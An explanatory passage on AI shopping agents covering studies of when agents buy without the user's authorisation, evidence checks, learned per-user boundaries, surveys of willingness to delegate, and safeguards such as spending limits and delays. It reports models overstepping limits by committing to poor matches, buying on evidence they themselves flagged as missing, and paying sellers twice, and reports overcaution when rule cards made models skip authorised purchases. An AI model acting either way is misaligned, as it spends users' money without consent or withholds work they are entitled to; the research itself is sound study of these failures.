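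A third idea is for users to hold their own taste profiles, correct them and decide which agents may read them. Users could then more easily leave an agent that served them badly, because they could take their profile to another. However, people may approve a wrong profile after a glance, and keeping the profile private doesn't hide what the agent's behaviour reveals. Alavi and Nozari suggest technical remedies, such as using an intermediary to make shoppers anonymous or periodically changing the profile an agent uses. Both would make the agent's choices less personal.

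Lawmakers could instead limit what companies do with taste data, for example by letting an agent use a purchase history to choose a coat but not to set its price. They could also require companies to delete old records, but agents would then know less and serve people less well, as Wayfair's recommender did with only a week of browsing to learn from. A rule against using the data for pricing would avoid most of that loss, though regulators would need access to companies' systems to check that they obeyed it.

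## Why a good match is not permission to buy

An agent can know its user's taste, ignore every sales trick and still buy something the user hadn't agreed to. Suppose a shopper who has complained in several reviews about narrow shoes asks an agent for new trainers. The agent finds a discounted pair in the style the shopper likes, but the product page doesn't give the width. A preference model may well rank this pair first. The agent still has to decide whether to buy it or check with the shopper.

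Authorisation is the user's consent to a particular action by the agent. A saved payment card makes a purchase possible but doesn't authorise it. Liking an item doesn't authorise its purchase either, since someone who would welcome a pair of trainers as a suggestion may be annoyed if the agent buys them. People can also authorise purchases without caring much about the item, as when they let an agent reorder whichever washing-up liquid is cheapest.

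Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, treat liking and authorisation as two separate functions:

- φ(p, u), between 0 and 1, is how well product p fits the preferences of user u.
- π(p, e, u) is the furthest the agent may go without asking, given the evidence e. It has three levels: don't buy, confirm first, and buy automatically.

For the trainers, the match score φ might be 0.95 while the permission π is "confirm first". A better match in style would raise φ, but the shopper still wouldn't know whether the shoes were wide enough.

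### A test that changes one condition at a time

Shimizu and colleagues built their test from reviews by real Amazon customers who had raised the same concern, such as fit, about at least two clothing or shoe purchases. They added hotel bookings based on concerns in Booking.com reviews. In each scenario, every condition at first favoured a purchase, and the researchers then changed one condition at a time.

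| Condition | Starting version | Changed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Product evidence | Settles the shopper's concern | Missing, or reviews disagree |
| Returnability | Returnable within 30 days for about $8 | Final sale |
| Price | 60% of the shopper's stated limit | From 12% to 90% of the limit |
| Urgency | In stock | Low stock, likely to sell out |
| Fit with taste | Good | Poor |

A few versions combined several changes, such as a suspiciously deep discount from a seller with no ratings. The product and the request stayed the same, so the researchers could attribute a change in behaviour to the conditions they had altered.

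Fifteen people judged 270 cases. They imagined being the shopper and chose the furthest action they would let the agent take without confirmation. One person judged every case and the others judged 60 each, so each case had four or five judgments. Sixteen models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba then chose actions in scenarios of the same kind.

Even when an item was well matched, well documented, returnable and within budget, people withheld automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgments. They wanted to confirm first in 33 and didn't want the purchase at all in four. By their standards, an agent that bought every such item would exceed its authority more often than not.

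When models were told that an item was a poor match for the shopper's taste, they still committed to it in 89% of cases, nearly always by going to the checkout or paying. People allowed an automatic purchase in only 29% of their judgments of such cases. Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 models committed to 57% to 77% of poor matches, but to none of the items whose pages lacked the information the shopper needed.

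Other models were less careful, especially when the user's instruction was permissive. The researchers tried five instructions, ranging from buying only if confident to "just buy the best match". Under the most cautious instruction, every model held back from buying clothing when the evidence was missing or conflicting. Under the most permissive, they held back only 60% of the time on average. In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model had itself reported that the evidence was missing or conflicting, so misreading the page can't explain most of these purchases.

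Final sales produced a similar gap. Nearly everyone wanted to confirm purchases they couldn't return, but with the most permissive instruction the models held back from only 17% of final-sale clothing purchases. A low-stock warning on an item with no evidence made people more cautious but made several models more likely to buy.

The rates depend heavily on the prompt. The main prompt said that the user had delegated the purchase and didn't want to be contacted unless "truly necessary", which pushes a model towards buying. In the fully favourable cases, the models bought 34% of the time with the most cautious instruction and 97% with the most permissive. The models tested don't include newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4. The finding that models give poor taste too little weight and often disregard gaps they have reported is more informative than any single percentage.

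### A separate check of the evidence

Shimizu and colleagues tried having a second, cheaper model check the evidence before each purchase. It read only the shopper's concern and the product information, and judged whether the information resolved the concern. If it didn't, the system replaced the purchase with a request for confirmation. For the trainers, the shopper would be told that the page didn't list a width.

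When the researchers applied this check to the models' recorded decisions on clothing, it stopped every purchase based on weak evidence. With the most permissive instruction, it produced 181 requests for confirmation, while confirming every purchase would have required 657. It triggered a needless request for 2% of purchases with good evidence. The buying model's own assessment would have caught 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence.

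Real product pages would be harder to assess. The researchers wrote the evidence to be clearly sufficient, missing or conflicting, whereas a shop might describe a narrow shoe as "roomy". The check also considers only the evidence, so it would pass a final-sale item or a poor match.

### Learning one person's boundary

A single rule can't suit everyone, because people disagreed widely about when an agent should ask. Their agreement was about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. To see whether each person's judgments followed a pattern, Shimizu and colleagues used logistic regression, which turns a score into the probability that the person would allow an automatic purchase. The formula is the same as in the model for plain and patterned shirts, and the score is a starting value plus a weight for each condition. Suppose one shopper has a score of 1 when everything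 is favourable, and missing evidence subtracts 3. The probability is then 73% in the favourable case and 12% for the trainers. Another shopper might have a score of −1, or 27%, even when everything is favourable, so the agent should still ask that person.

The researchers fitted the weights to some of each person's judgments and predicted the rest. With 30 to 40 labelled cases, the median score was 0.79, with individual scores from 0.61 to 0.93. Many people rarely allowed automatic purchases, so their answers were easy to guess, which makes the median less impressive. In a separate comparison, always predicting a person's most common answer was right 68% of the time, compared with 72% for the best single combination of model and instruction. A personal boundary that also made slight use of other people's labels was right 82% of the time.

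Few shoppers would label 40 imaginary purchases, but an agent could collect labels as it worked. A "yes" to a purchase doesn't show whether the agent needed to ask, so it would also have to find out whether the person would have been happy for it to go ahead alone. This is a separate question from taste, because someone can be certain that they like a coat and still want to approve the payment.

The boundary didn't transfer between clothing and hotels. A model fitted to one kind of purchase predicted the correct outcome, out of the three, for the other kind only 31% to 32% of the time, about as often as random guessing. When tested on the same kind of purchase it was fitted to, it was right 83% to 91% of the time. All the labels came from one member of the research team, so this test is weak evidence about people in general.

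Part of the failure may come from participants being more willing in general to allow automatic purchase for hotels than for clothes. They allowed it in 50% of hotel judgments and 25% of clothing judgments. An agent using a boundary learned from clothes would therefore ask too often about hotels, even if cancellation terms mattered equally in both. Until an agent has evidence about a new kind of purchase, it seems safer for it to ask before buying.

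### Turning the boundary into written rules

A boundary learned by logistic regression helps only if the agent stays within it. The researchers converted each person's weights into a policy card, a short list of rules such as "confirm before buying an item that can't be returned", and added it to the agent's prompt. The table shows how often four of the models bought automatically without the person's authorisation.

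| Model | Without the card | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

All sixteen models improved, by an average of 35 percentage points. But they also became too cautious in some cases, failing to make 36% of authorised purchases, up from 15%. The researchers fitted the cards to the same cases they used for the test, so the result shows that models can partly follow a person's rules, but not that the rules would suit that person's next purchase.

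Participants were playing a role throughout the study, which limits all of its results. They judged synthetic cases about another person's shoes and hotels, with none of their own money at stake. Most came from the researchers' professional and academic network, and two became co-authors of the paper, although excluding those two didn't change the main results. Nobody judged the same case twice, so some of what looks like a personal boundary could be a passing opinion, though pure chance wouldn't make a person's answers predictable from their other answers.

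### What people say they would delegate

The participants' reluctance fits a survey that Shimizu and colleagues cite. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy Accenture, surveyed 25,590 people in 16 countries. Of these, 74% would let an agent do routine tasks such as reordering or arranging a return. Only 32% would let it choose a purchase for them to approve, and 9% would let it buy on its own within limits they set.

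Willingness to allow autonomous buying was highest for recurring services such as insurance and phone contracts, at 12.5%. It was 8.6% for groceries and other routine supplies, and between 7% and 8.1% for travel and for lifestyle purchases such as fashion. The fifteen participants were much more willing to delegate hotels than clothes, but there is no sign of such a large difference in the survey.

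Other surveys give very different totals, mainly because their questions differ. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a survey by the marketing agency Croud in which 69% of Americans said they would let AI buy something without their approval of the individual transaction. Someone who would allow this only for bin bags could count towards that 69%. Gartner's *Survey Finds Consumers Want AI Shopping Help, But Not AI Purchase Decisions* (2026), which covered 322 US consumers, found that at most 11% were willing to let AI make the purchase decision, even for cheap goods such as household supplies.

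Wording can change the answers even within one survey. In the Accenture study, 74% said they would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them, which is hard to reconcile with the 9% who would let it buy autonomously. Most people are also guessing about something they haven't tried. In surveys for the logistics company Radial, reported by Chain Store Age, only 6% had ordered through an AI agent, and 53% would require approval before any purchase.

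### The cost of asking

Asking before every purchase respects these wishes, and Muse and ChatGPT Wallet both work this way. But each request takes some of the user's time and attention. A simple rule is to ask when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the purchase is a mistake, d is the chance that the user would catch the mistake if asked, L is the loss it would cause, and c is the cost of the interruption.

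Suppose a shopper would pay $1 to avoid an interruption. The trainers have a 30% chance of being too narrow, and returning them would take $20 worth of postage and trouble. If the shopper would catch 80% of such mistakes when asked, asking saves 0.3 × 0.8 × $20 = $4.80 on average, so the agent should ask. For the usual milk, with a 1% chance of a $2 mistake, asking saves less than two cents, which doesn't justify the interruption.

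The needless questions about milk can also get the shopper into the habit of pressing "approve" without reading. If that happens, d might fall from 80% to 10%, and asking about the trainers would save only $0.60, which is less than the interruption costs.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether letting users set rules in advance protects them better than two other arrangements. Each of 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For another, a model decided which actions needed approval. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information,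 deleting something and reading private data.

| | User approves every action | Model decides when to ask | User writes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules protected users less than requiring approval for every action, and the time they saved was too small to distinguish from chance. Users chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules seldom decided anything in advance. When the agent asked, users usually agreed. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

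It isn't clear why people who had written rules approved more. Of the rule-writers who were asked, 61% accepted the lounge pass, compared with 32% in the group that had to approve or reject every action. Only rule-writers with an "ask" rule saw the request, but 31 of the 35 had one, so selection can't explain much of the difference. Rule-writers may have felt that their rules were protecting them, though Yan didn't test this. The actions had no real consequences, and a single session of a few minutes can't show how people would respond to months of requests.

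Narrower rules might work better. "Ask before spending money" covers both the taxi the user requested and the lounge pass they didn't. Yan suggests that an agent could notice repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule, such as always allowing messages to a particular person. A shopping agent could similarly offer to reorder the usual milk without asking, but still ask about new products.

Asking for confirmation is also better at catching the agent's mistakes than the user's impulses. Yan had asked people beforehand how they wanted the agent to handle some of the same actions. They later approved 24 of the 56 unrequested actions that they had said it should never take. Someone tempted by a coat in a flash sale late at night will probably approve the purchase if the agent asks at that moment. It is still difficult to recognise an impulse from behaviour, but some safeguards can help even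 if the agent doesn't recognise one.

### Spending limits

Agents seem to respect a clear spending limit. In the test by Shimizu and colleagues, raising the price to 120% of the shopper's limit cut purchases to 0.4%. Below the limit, price made little difference unless the instruction was cautious. An agent given an absolute maximum of $300 may therefore be about as willing to spend $270 as $40.

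*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested twelve models with real payments, though the purchases were small items of financial data from simulated sellers. The models succeeded in 304 of 324 runs where the main challenge was staying within a budget. But when a seller asked them to pay again for something they had already bought, they paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. A spending limit caps the total loss but doesn't prevent wasteful purchases below it, so it is useful to check past receipts as well. The researchers work for BlockRun, which runs the service the models operated through.

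The agent must also check the spending limit just before it pays. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on computer hardware, then corrects the figure to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. Because the agent checked the limit only at the start, it agrees to a price above the new one. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026), which proposes design principles for online fashion shops, similarly argues that paying, or accepting a different seller, requires authority that can be inspected at that moment.

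Neither experiment measured whether spending limits reduce regret. A limit on each purchase could stop someone from buying an expensive coat on impulse, but most limits would be far too high to stop them from buying large bags of crisps. A monthly cap on snacks would suit that problem better, though the user could still spend the whole amount in the first week.

### Cooling-off delays and returns

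A delay gives an impulse time to fade before the user pays. Sin, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Dark patterns in online shopping*, tested a very short delay with about 2,000 people. Each person chose the product they most wanted from a list of ten, usually with a sales message beside it, and rated their urge to buy it from 1 to 7. Some then watched a two-minute video before rating their urge again.

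Waiting reduced the urge to buy with two of the four messages tested. With a "limited time offer" message, the average urge was 4.32 after the wait, compared with 5.30 in a group that didn't wait. With a message that only five were left, the averages were 4.80 and 5.20, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Listing reasons for and against the purchase reduced the urge with three of the messages, including a glowing customer review, where waiting made no clear difference.

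All the purchases were hypothetical, so the experiment can't show whether people would have bought less. The two-minute delay is also much shorter than the delays that might matter most. *Financial technologies (FinTech) for mental health* (2022) suggests keeping items in the basket for 24 or 48 hours, perhaps only above a certain price or late at night, but doesn't test the idea.

Evidence from real purchases is less direct. In *Behavioral Food Subsidies*, Brownback, Imas and Kuhn (2020) tested healthy-food subsidies in a field experiment with low-income grocery shoppers. Combining a choice of subsidy with a waiting period before the shopping trip raised healthy purchases by 61% compared with a subsidy alone. This figure doesn't show what the wait would achieve without the choice. It also concerns only healthy food, and people can regret other purchases for reasons unrelated to health.

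A shopping agent could delay purchases from any shop, including one whose checkout encourages haste. It could put a coat on a list at 11 p.m. and ask the user about it the next evening. The user would sometimes miss a genuine discount or the last coat in their size, and delaying nappies or medicine would be absurd. The user could therefore choose which kinds of purchase to delay, and cancel the delay when they had a good reason to hurry.

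However, people may not choose the protection they need. Sadoff and colleagues found that just offering grocery shoppers the chance to give up later swaps had little effect on their behaviour or welfare. An agent could delay purchases by default and let the user turn the delay off, but none of these studies tested this with purchases made by an agent.

For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This idea is also untested, and it protects only users who see the countdown in time. In the Radial surveys, 39% of people said they would need to be able to review or cancel an agent's purchases without penalty.

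Easy returns give the user more time, but the user has to send an unwanted coat back, whereas a delayed purchase can lapse if they do nothing. Easy returns might even encourage impulse purchases by making them feel less risky. Shimizu and colleagues tested how returnability affects what people authorise, but not whether people send back purchases they regret. An agent could make returning the coat easier by asking a week after delivery whether the user wants to keep it and, if not, booking the courier.
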